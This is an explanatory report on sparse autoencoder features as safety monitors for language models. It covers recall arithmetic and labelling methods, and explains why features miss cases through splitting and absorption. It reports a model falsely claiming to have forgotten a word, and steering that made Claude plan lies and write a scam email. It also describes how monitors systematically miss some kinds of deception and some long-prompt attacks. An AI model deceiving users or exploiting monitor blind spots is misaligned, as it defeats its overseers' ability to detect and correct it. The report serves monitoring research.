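# Why feature recall matters when dictionary features serve as safety monitors

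## What dictionary features are and how they came to be proposed as monitors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, here a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script or bugs in computer code, and some respond to text about deception, secrecy or biological weapons. People who work on AI safety are interested in this last group because a feature that became active whenever a model deceived its user would make a natural alarm. The quality of the alarm would depend largely on recall, the share of real cases in which the feature is active. Researchers usually check a feature by starting from the texts on which it is most active, which gives them little information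 about the cases it misses.

### The encoder and the decoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. The individual numbers, called neurons, often have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. This works because only a few concepts are present at any moment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions.

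Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activity at one token. For each feature $i$, the encoder computes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the model's activity, adds a constant, and is active on that token if the result comes out above zero. "Active" and "fires" mean nothing more than that. The decoder then rebuilds the original activity from the active features:

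$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}^{dec}_i\|$$

The first term grows as the copy differs more from the original. The second penalizes feature activity, weighted by $\lambda$, which keeps the number of active features low. Neither term refers to a concept, so the loss does not directly penalize a feature for firing on only half of all lies, provided that the rest of the dictionary reconstructs the original well.

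In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied these formulas to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activity from halfway through the model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the rebuilt activity explained at least 65% of the variance of the original. Any given feature is therefore usually inactive. The paper's appendix treats inactivity as the default and activation as the case to understand, which is sensible for working out what a feature means. A monitor, however, treats inactivity as an all-clear, so the inactive cases need checking too.

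### Precision, recall and the linear probe

Take an invented case: 10,000 conversations, in 100 of which a model deceives its user, and a feature with the label "deception".

| | Deception present | Deception absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Feature silent | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of real instances on which the detector fires, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires, here 10 out of 9,900, or about 0.1%. Someone can work out the precision by reading the 50 alarms. To work out the recall, they would also have to find the 60 missed conversations among the 9,950 that raised no alarm, about one in every 166.

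Interpretability papers often use "specificity" to mean something close to precision, and "sensitivity" to mean recall. (In medical statistics, specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.) Bricken and colleagues set out to show both for a handful of features, choosing ones where a simple program can estimate whether the concept is present. Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. In the random samples, however, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired on those instead. Where the model's vocabulary splits a character into several tokens, the main feature also typically fires only on the last one.

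"Towards Monosemanticity" put more effort into testing specificity than sensitivity, on the grounds that specificity matters more for ruling out features that mix unrelated concepts, as the neuron that responded to Korean text did. That was the right priority for testing whether features have one meaning, but it is the wrong one for an alarm, and much later work has kept it.

The older way to find a direction for a concept is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, on labelled examples of the model's raw activity. A probe has nearly the same form as one line of the encoder, a weighted sum plus a constant, but its weights are learned differently. Training a probe for deception requires collecting examples of deception and of its absence, whereas the SAE learns its features without labels.

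Templeton and colleagues argue that an SAE has advantages over probes. A dictionary is trained once and yields millions of features, and finding the relevant ones typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts, while each new probe may need its own dataset. A dictionary can also reveal associations that nobody thought to look for. Both points are fair, but a probe's dataset also makes it possible to hold back some positive examples and count how many the probe misses. An SAE user who skips building a dataset has no such examples to test on. The team also compared features with probes built from the same few examples, and found the features easier to interpret and better at steering the model. They did not conclude from this that probes are worse in general, and neither test measures detection.

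### How a feature gets its label

Features in a dictionary are numbered but come without descriptions. Because there can be millions of them, another language model usually works out what each one represents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a three-step procedure for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. First, they run the model being studied over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. They then show a language model forty short excerpts in which a given feature was active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask for a brief description. Finally, they give the description to a scoring model and test how well that model can use it to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts.

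The choice of excerpts strongly affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the top examples, those that activate the feature most strongly, they got concise labels that described those examples well but didn't cover the weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range of activation gave wider coverage but made some labels too broad to mean much. Bricken and colleagues had already warned that many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one when a person inspects just the top examples, so their human rater scored samples from eleven levels of activation, between the maximum and zero. This guards against a misleading label, but it still examines only texts on which the feature fires, strongly or weakly.

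The same holds for the main check in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For each of four features, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations and had Claude 3 Opus grade them on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the proposed description very well. All of these examples fall in the top row of the table above.

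Silent texts are used only at the scoring step, and only in some methods. In simulation, the older method, a language model guesses the feature's activation on each token from the description alone, and researchers compare the guesses with the true values. They have run it mostly on texts that activate the feature, sometimes with random texts mixed in. Detection, a newer method, uses silent texts more deliberately. The scorer reads whole excerpts and, using only the description, sorts those that activate the feature from those that don't. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each per feature.

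A good detection score can be mistaken for evidence that a feature has good recall, because Paulo and colleagues say that the method measures both precision and recall. They mean the precision and recall of the description as a predictor of the feature. When the feature is the detector, the two quantities swap. The description's recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers, which is the feature's precision. The description's precision is the share of matching texts on which the feature fires, which is the feature's recall, so the method can in principle measure the recall that a monitor needs.

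The way the test samples texts can hide low recall. Suppose a concept occurs in one text out of 1,000, the feature fires on exactly half of the texts that contain it and on nothing else, and the scorer makes no mistakes. The feature's recall is 50%. The test draws 100 texts on which the feature fires, and all of them match the label. It draws another 100 at random from the texts on which the feature doesn't fire, of which about one in 2,000 contains the concept. Roughly 19 out of 20 such tests will include no missed cases, and the label will get a perfect score. If a missed case does turn up, it counts against the label as a sign that the wording is too broad, and the obvious fix is to narrow the wording.

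Label scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description, on two language models. For every scoring method they tried, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. Detection scores were the most stable, but even then the ten best-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another draw from the same texts. Choosing alarm features by their label scores is therefore partly random.

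Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was harder to quantify than specificity, because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept in an unbiased way and because a feature may represent something narrower than its top examples suggest. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and they left further evaluation to future work. Later work measured sensitivity directly. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), for instance, a language model writes new texts similar to a feature's activating examples, and the score is the share of those texts on which the feature fires.

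### The safety features of Claude 3 Sonnet

The idea of using features as monitors dates from the method's first success with language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed what a good decomposition would allow, and the second item was monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature. They added the condition that the description of when a feature fires must hold on a diverse dataset, possibly including artificial examples made to test it. Their own model had a single layer and contained nothing that needed monitoring for safety.

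Templeton and colleagues made the idea more concrete by finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet for security flaws and backdoors in code, flattery, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. They also found features related to deception and power, including manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The top examples for these features fit the labels and show what sort of text the labels come from. Those for "treacherous turns" include a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete and a platform that brings in advertising after it has won its market. Those for "biding time" are mostly dialogue about waiting for revenge. The training data for the SAEs contained no conversations between a user and an assistant, which is where a monitor would have to work. The researchers found it somewhat reassuring that the features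 carried over to images, which were also absent from training.

Besides the top examples, the main evidence was steering, in which researchers force a feature to a high value and watch what the model does. With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user while reasoning on a scratchpad. With the scam feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. Steering is good evidence that a feature has a causal role in the behaviour, but a monitor needs the feature to be active whenever the behaviour occurs. A feature that can cause a lie when forced need not be active in every lie the model tells.

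In one case study, the model said something untrue without being steered to do so. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. Among the features active just before the answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted this feature's involvement, and they present that as a strength of the method. It is a strength for discovery, but a monitor's designer has to choose the features beforehand, and someone choosing by label would have started with deception and secrecy.

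The team drew modest conclusions, writing that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They warned readers not to infer much from the existence of a deception feature, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Any model trained on novels will need some way to represent deceit. They also noted that their features often respond both to abstract discussion of a topic and to concrete instances of it. The security feature, for example, responds to talk about vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. They hoped that this breadth would help to catch specific instances. It may well help recall, but it also means that a conversation about lying can trigger the monitor just as a lie would.

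### An alarm or a clue

Still, the paper names intended uses for features, though it does not separate monitoring from auditing. Monitoring means checking each interaction of a model in use and raising an alarm on suspect ones. It covers one hope described in the paper, which was to know reliably whether a model is deceiving its user and to detect and stop help with biological weapons. Auditing means investigating a model, usually before release, to find out whether it has a hidden or harmful tendency. One question the paper lists for future work belongs here: whether features could reveal that further training had made a model more likely to misbehave.

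An auditor can use a feature as a clue. If it fires on one transcript out of a thousand and that transcript turns out to show real deception, the auditor has learned something important and can follow it up with steering, further prompts or plain reading. The finding is still useful even though the feature didn't fire on the other 999. The case of the forgotten word was a small audit of this kind, since the researchers already knew that the answer was untrue and looked for features that might explain it. In monitoring, nobody knows beforehand which answers are untrue, and every case where the feature doesn't fire passes as harmless.

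Some uses depend even more on treating a feature's inactivity as evidence that a behaviour is absent. Templeton and colleagues suggest that future work might, for example, support the claim that suppressing or activating certain features could give high assurance that Claude will not offer useful advice on weapons of mass destruction. They also mention the hope that interpretability might serve as a test set for safety, and so support a positive case that a model is safe. Both uses would fail if the model could produce the behaviour while the chosen features activated as they do on harmless text.

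A feature that people have validated on its top examples may still miss the behaviour a monitor is meant to catch. To find out how often it catches the behaviour, researchers have to collect texts that contain it, whether or not the feature fired on them, and count how many the feature fired on.

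## What missed cases cost: the arithmetic of alarms and silence

A feature's top examples let a researcher estimate $P(\text{concept present}\mid\text{strong activation})$, the probability that a concept is present when the feature is strongly active. Recall is the reverse, $P(\text{activation}\mid\text{concept present})$, the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the company's interpretability team, defines both.

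Bayes' rule links them. Write $D$ for deception in a conversation and $A$ for an active feature:

$$P(A\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(D)}$$

Suppose every activation is genuine, so $P(D\mid A)=1$. Recall then equals the number of activations divided by the number of deceptive conversations, and can be anywhere from just above zero to one. Twenty genuine top examples show that the feature caught twenty cases. That is a fifth of them if there were 100, and one in 500 if there were 10,000. A researcher can't tell which from the top examples, because they don't reveal the base rate, $P(D)$.

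### A million conversations

Suppose a company runs a deception feature over 1,000,000 conversations, in 100 of which the model deceives its user. The feature has a recall of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. It fires on 30 of the 100 deceptive conversations and on about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest ones, which makes about 1,030 alarms. With $p$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the precision:

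$$P(D\mid A)=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}=\frac{0.3\times 0.0001}{0.3\times 0.0001+0.001\times 0.9999}\approx 0.029$$

About 3% of the alarms are correct, so a random sample of 20 would contain, on average, fewer than one real case. The 20 examples with the strongest activations may still all be real cases if the false alarms come from weaker activations.

The same rule applies when the feature stays silent:

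$$P(D\mid \text{not }A)=\frac{(1-r)p}{(1-r)p+(1-f)(1-p)}=\frac{0.7\times 0.0001}{0.7\times 0.0001+0.999\times 0.9999}\approx 0.00007$$

Before anyone looks at the feature, the chance that a given conversation is deceptive is 1 in 10,000. After the feature has stayed silent, it is 0.7 in 10,000. Here are both calculations again for a feature with a recall of 0.95 and the same false-positive rate:

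| | Recall 0.3 | Recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations flagged | 30 | 95 |
| Deceptive conversations missed | 70 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| Chance of deception after silence | 0.7 in 10,000 | 0.05 in 10,000 |

An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by $r/f$, and silence multiplies them by $(1-r)/(1-f)$. Since $f$ is tiny, the second factor is almost exactly $1-r$, the miss rate, so the evidence from silence depends almost entirely on recall. Raising recall from 0.3 to 0.95 strengthens the evidence from an alarm about threefold (a factor of 950 instead of 300), but it strengthens the evidence from silence fourteenfold (a factor of 0.05 instead of 0.7).

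Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies the same two formulas to computer security. He imagines a small site that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. He observes that the probability of no intrusion given no alarm stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate, and he sees no cause for concern in that. The arithmetic is right, but the probability is high because intrusions are rare, and the detector barely changes it. In the example above, a conversation on which the feature does not fire has a 99.993% probability of being honest, compared with 99.990% when the monitor is switched off. The number of missed cases, 70 for one feature and 5 for the other, is a better guide to the harm that remains.

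The base rate in this example is invented, and a real operator would rarely know the true rate well. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation, works through a hypothetical deployment of 100,000 interactions in which precision varies more than tenfold with the base rate while the defence stays the same. It recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For the deception feature, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise precision to 23%, and 1 in 100,000 would cut it to 0.3%. The factor of 0.7 for silence would not change, provided the mix of deceptions stayed the same.

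### Where to set the threshold

The operator of a monitor decides how high a feature's activation must be to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more deception and brings in more false alarms. Let $B$ be the harm avoided by catching one more case and $C$ the cost of reviewing one more false alarm. If a lower threshold adds $\Delta r$ to recall and $\Delta f$ to the false-positive rate, the average gain per conversation is $p\,\Delta r\,B$ and the average cost is $(1-p)\,\Delta f\,C$. The change pays for itself when

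$$\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta f}>\frac{C}{B}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The left side is the slope of the detector's ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. The rule is standard in medicine. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, states an equivalent condition for diagnostic tests, and *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies it to choose cut-offs for liver stiffness.

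If a lower threshold raised the deception feature's recall from 0.3 to 0.5 and its false-positive rate from 0.001 to 0.01, reviewers would catch 20 more deceptive conversations and read about 9,000 more honest ones, or 450 for each extra catch. At five minutes each, that is about 37.5 hours of reading per extra catch. Few companies would spend that long to catch a model that claimed to have read a document it only skimmed, but the time seems worthwhile if the model was hiding sabotage in a customer's code.

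The trade should be judged by the precision of the extra alarms, about 1 in 450. The average precision over all alarms is higher and would make the trade look better than it is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes how to work out the relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm by asking people an easier question, which is how high the risk must be before they would act. If a man would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it, he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. Similarly, an operator who would read a conversation only if it had at least a 3% chance of being deceptive treats a missed deception as about 32 times as harmful as a false alarm, and should refuse the trade above.

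People who don't choose a cost ratio still use one implicitly. Youden's index, a popular default in clinical research, picks the threshold that maximizes recall minus the false-positive rate. Smits shows that the cost ratio this index implies depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it weights one miss the same as 9,999 false alarms, a ratio hardly anyone would choose deliberately.

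*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind explicitly weighted false alarms against misses for probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The team weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss still counted for much more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. An earlier version used a weight of fifty, which would equate one miss with about 200 false alarms at the same attack rate, but the team dropped it because the miss rates were extremely high.

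When the weighting changed, the type of probe that they selected for further experiments went from missing 16.7% of short attacks to missing 8.6%, while its false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.21% to 0.7%. At those rates, the million conversations in the example would yield 8 more catches and about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 600 false alarms for each additional attack caught. That trade is worthwhile only under the later weighting.

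A sparse autoencoder feature has a further limit that a probe does not have. The ReLU step turns every negative value into zero, so no threshold can separate the deceptive conversations at zero from the others at zero. If the feature is at zero on 70 of the 100 deceptive conversations, the operator cannot raise recall above 30% by lowering the threshold. An engineer could read the weighted sum before the ReLU step, which does vary. But negative values aren't used to rebuild the model's activity, and the people who label features don't look at them, so there is little reason to expect them to track deception.

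### The case for precision

Reviewers have limited time. Suppose they can read 100 flagged conversations out of the million, and compare two features. One is precise, with a recall of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It raises about 40 alarms, the reviewers read them all, and they find 30 deceptive conversations. The other is sensitive, with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100. It raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 95 are correct, and a random hundred of them will contain about one real case. The precise feature misses 70% of all deception and still delivers thirty times as many catches. (The reviewers could start with the sensitive feature's strongest activations instead, but that amounts to raising its threshold.)

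Axelsson's calculation supports the same conclusion. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, two thirds of his alarms are real. If the detection rate drops to 0.7, the share falls only to 58%. More false alarms lower precision much further: at 100 a day, it is about 2% even with perfect detection, and he expects that nobody would respond. Axelsson believes that a low share of real alarms would quickly teach a security officer to ignore all of them, even when there was time to investigate each one. He offers this as an opinion and did not measure the effect. He also cites a piece of security lore, that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the guards lax. People almost certainly stop heeding an alarm that is nearly always wrong, but he does not establish how much precision they need to keep paying attention.

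The precision a monitor needs also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates a break-even point for a monitor that interrupts a model when a step in its reasoning looks wrong. In one setting, the monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve the model's answers overall. Interruptions often threw Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, off a correct line of reasoning, so the monitor would need a precision of 56% to 59% to break even. A false alarm that only sends a transcript to a reader wastes a few minutes, but one that blocks a paying customer or shuts down an account does much more harm.

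A language model could read the alarms before people do, which weakens the argument from limited time. Kramár and colleagues combine a probe that needs little compute with a language model that reads only the requests on which the probe is uncertain. When about 8% of requests were passed on, the combination had a lower error than either part alone, although the error bars were wide. The sensitive feature's 10,100 alarms are about 1% of the traffic, well below that 8%, so a language model could read them all, and people would see only the ones it passed on.

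Automatic readers also discard real cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests ways of sorting computer-security alerts. Some pipelines achieved few false alarms by discarding real attacks, and recall fell from 0.53 to between 0.30 and 0.41 after the language model read the alerts. In another pipeline, where better detection rules filtered the alerts first, a language model removed three quarters of the remaining false alarms and lost no attacks. So a second reader can improve poor precision, at some risk to recall. It cannot recover conversations that the first stage missed, so the whole system's recall cannot exceed that of the first stage.

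The useful figure for comparing detectors is therefore recall at a false-positive rate that the reviewers can handle. Researchers often report AUROC instead, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC summarizes all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, but a recall of only 0.30 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Two other classifiers reached recalls of 0.93 and above 0.99 on the same test, so recall this low is avoidable, but the example's figure of 0.3 does match that of a real classifier. ShieldGemma's false-positive rate was also ten times the one in the example. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 0.3% of its alarms would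 be correct.

### Many chances to catch the same model

Seventy misses in a hundred may matter less if a model deceives often. If the feature catches each instance with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ instances is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If a feature with recall $r=0.3$ detects each instance independently, the probability that it catches at least one is 0.83 after five instances and 0.999 after twenty. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever deceives users could then do well with a feature that misses most cases.

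Repetition helps a monitor catch bad behavior only if somebody reads the alarms. Twenty deceptive conversations would produce about six correct alarms among a thousand false ones. If reviewers have time for only one alarm in ten, the effective recall is 0.03, and the chance of finding at least one of the twenty drops to 46%. Repetition also doesn't help when a single instance does the damage, as with a usable answer to a question about building a weapon.

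The formula's main weakness is its assumption that detections are independent. A recall of 0.3 can mean that the feature has a 30% chance of firing on any instance of deception. It can also mean that the feature always fires on 30% of the kinds of deception, perhaps those that resemble scenes from novels, and never on the rest. Both features would score 0.3 on a test set that mixes all kinds. But if a model deceives its users twenty times in the same way, the first feature will almost certainly catch it, while the second has only a 0.3 probability of catching it. More instances don't raise that probability, because for any kind of deception on which the second feature never fires, $r$ is zero and so is the chance of a hit, whatever the value of $n$.

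Kramár and colleagues give an example of this in their tests of a simple linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt. The probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, mostly filled with computer code. If an evaluator had pooled equal numbers of both, recall would have been 44%, and the formula would have predicted near-certain detection of anyone who made twenty attempts. For someone whose twenty attempts were all long, the 1% recall gives about a 16% chance of detection, and even that assumes the attempts are independent.

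Misses can also become correlated when the model changes. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments with Gemma-3, a small open model from Google, a direction fitted to the instruction-tuned version caught 75% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A direction fitted to the base version and carried over to the instruction-tuned version caught 17.5%. Harmful prompts were still just as easy to separate from harmless ones, but along a different direction. A monitor that wasn't refitted after the change would have lost most of its recall on every kind of prompt at once, even though its own weights hadn't changed.

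This makes correlated misses more dangerous than low average recall. If misses are independent, the monitor will eventually catch a behaviour that is repeated, and an operator can calculate how soon. Correlated misses can continue indefinitely, and they accumulate in the kinds of cases the monitor fails to detect. A user who finds a phrasing that raises no alarm will use it again. If developers retrain a model whenever an alarm turns out to be correct, they remove the deceptions that the feature detects and leave the others, so the feature's recall on the remaining deceptions falls even though the feature hasn't changed.

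### How to measure recall

Researchers can't estimate recall from deceptive conversations found by following up alarms, because the feature would have caught every one of them and the measured recall would be 100%. The 2025 work on feature sensitivity has a milder form of this problem, because its test texts imitate ones that already activate the feature.

The most obvious way to find missed cases is to read the conversations on which the feature did not fire. In the example, about 999,000 such conversations contain 70 missed cases, so a reviewer would have to read about 14,000 for each miss. At five minutes per conversation, that would take nearly 1,200 hours, more than half a working year. For the feature with a recall of 0.95, the reviewer would have to read about 200,000 conversations per miss, so this method becomes less practical as the monitor improves. The reviewer would also have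 to recognise the deception, which is not always possible from the transcript alone.

Anthropic tried a less demanding version with four features from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 short snippets of text and rated how relevant the concept was to each, from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the snippets rated at least 9 and counted how many activated the feature on any token. This design is easier for the language model, which only has to recognise a concept when it appears rather than invent all the forms it takes, in realistic proportions. But the procedure found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that feature.

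Deception at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would pose the same difficulty, since 160,000 conversations would contain only about 16 cases. If the rater wrongly labels one honest conversation in 1,000 as deceptive, it will also add about 160 false positives, and a feature that correctly does not activate on them will seem to have missed them. Someone must therefore check the conversations labeled deceptive by hand, which is feasible because there would be fewer than 200. Alternatively, scenarios built to lead a model to deceive can supply as many positives as needed, but these may not resemble the deceptions that occur in use.

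A small sample is enough to expose a poor feature. With a true recall of 0.3, a feature would miss about seven of ten independent positives, and the chance of its catching all ten is less than 1 in 100,000. Showing that a feature is good takes more. If the true miss rate is $m$, the probability of seeing no misses in $n$ independent positives is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $m$ gives approximately

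$$m\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no misses, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of positives tested. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had seen no complications so far. A feature that catches 60 out of 60 positives probably misses fewer than 5% of such cases, and one that catches 300 out of 300 probably misses fewer than 1%.

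Those 60 positives must be independent and come from the population that the monitor will face. Sixty rewordings of one scenario may be little more than one test, because a feature that fires on the first will tend to fire on them all. To guard against blind spots, the testers should sample many kinds of deception and report recall for each, so ten kinds at 60 positives each require 600. They also need honest conversations, because a feature that was active on everything would score perfectly on a test made up only of deceptive ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out, about its own tests of eight monitors, that a set with only positive examples supports an estimate of recall but not of specificity.

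An operator who has measured a monitor's recall can use an absence of confirmed cases to limit the plausible base rate of deception. Suppose that reviewers check every alarm from $n$ conversations and find no real case. By the same reasoning as before, the base rate is below about $3/(nr)$ with 95% confidence, where $r$ is the recall. For a million conversations, that limit is 10 cases per million if recall is 0.3 and about 3 per million if it is 0.95. Similarly, when drug trials report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thorough their methods of detection were, which correspond to $n$ and $r$. If nobody has measured $r$, it could be close to zero for the kind of deception that matters, and a million conversations without a confirmed case would then put no limit on how often that deception occurs.

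## Why a feature with convincing top examples can stay silent

There are at least five reasons a feature can be inactive on a text that contains the concept in its label. The dictionary may have split the concept among several features. A more specific feature may have replaced it on that text. If only a limited number of features can be active at once, others may have crowded it out. The dictionary may have no direction for the concept. Or the model may not represent as a single thing what people describe with one word. Experiments support the first three reasons. The evidence for the last two is thinner and comes mostly from informal notes.

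### A concept split among several features

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower features often replace a single broad one, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. One of its dictionaries has a feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". The label "starts with L" would fit the top examples of either feature, but each feature would miss the other's cases.

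To detect such splits, the team trained a classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. For L, the second feature raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by about 0.08. For N, no added feature raised F1 by more than 0.01, so the test showed no sign that N was split across features.

Deception could split in the same way, say into separate features for forged documents, infidelity and misleading advertisements. If a language model labeled one of these features "deception" after reading forty excerpts, the label would be true of every excerpt but much broader than what the feature covers. Anthropic saw signs of this with broad topics in Claude 3 Sonnet. When the "brain sciences" feature was inactive on a relevant text, the researchers could often find another feature that was active, such as one that fires very close to the word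 "brain". When they charted which of the 50 most responsive features fired on each relevant snippet, the snippets seemed to fall into several types, with different features active on each. They concluded that one feature's sensitivity is weak evidence of how well the whole dictionary captures a concept.

Lowering the threshold does not help when a concept is split across features, because the lower-case feature does not respond to capitals. Combining the features helps, but it can also increase false alarms. Ten features with a false-positive rate of 0.001 each can have a joint rate of up to 0.01. In the example of a million conversations, that is up to about 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Someone also has to find the features to combine, and the concept may not appear in their labels.

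A larger dictionary tends to make splitting worse. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts from the smaller dictionary, with fewer features active at a time. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, and increased splitting is one plausible reason.

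### Absorption

A complete split leaves the broad concept with no feature of its own, while absorption leaves a broad feature that fails to fire on some of the examples it should cover. Chanin and colleagues coined the term after studying a Gemma Scope feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It had an F1 of 0.81 and fired on many S-words, but not on "short", where a feature for that particular word fired instead.

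The cause is the sparsity penalty, and two features are enough to show it. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" (the parent) and $\mathbf{v}$ its direction for "short" (the child). Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The model's activity is $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ on "short" and just $\mathbf{u}$ on other S-words. Now give the parent feature the encoder weights $\mathbf{u}-\delta\mathbf{v}$ and the child feature the decoder direction $\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u}$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's decoder direction remains $\mathbf{u}$, and the child's encoder weights remain $\mathbf{v}$. On "short", the parent's activation is

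$$(\mathbf{u}-\delta\mathbf{v})\cdot(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})=1-\delta$$

and the child's is 1. The decoder then rebuilds

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{u}+(\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u})=\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$$

The copy is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so the reconstruction term of the loss has no preference. The sparsity term does:

| Text | Parent and child active, $\delta=0$ | Sum | Parent and child active, $\delta=1$ | Sum |
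|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other S-words | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

If 20% of texts contain only the parent and 5% contain both, the average sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Training therefore pushes $\delta$ towards 1. The penalty given earlier in this report also multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Because the child's direction has grown to length $\sqrt{2}$, the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1. Full absorption still gives the lowest penalty.

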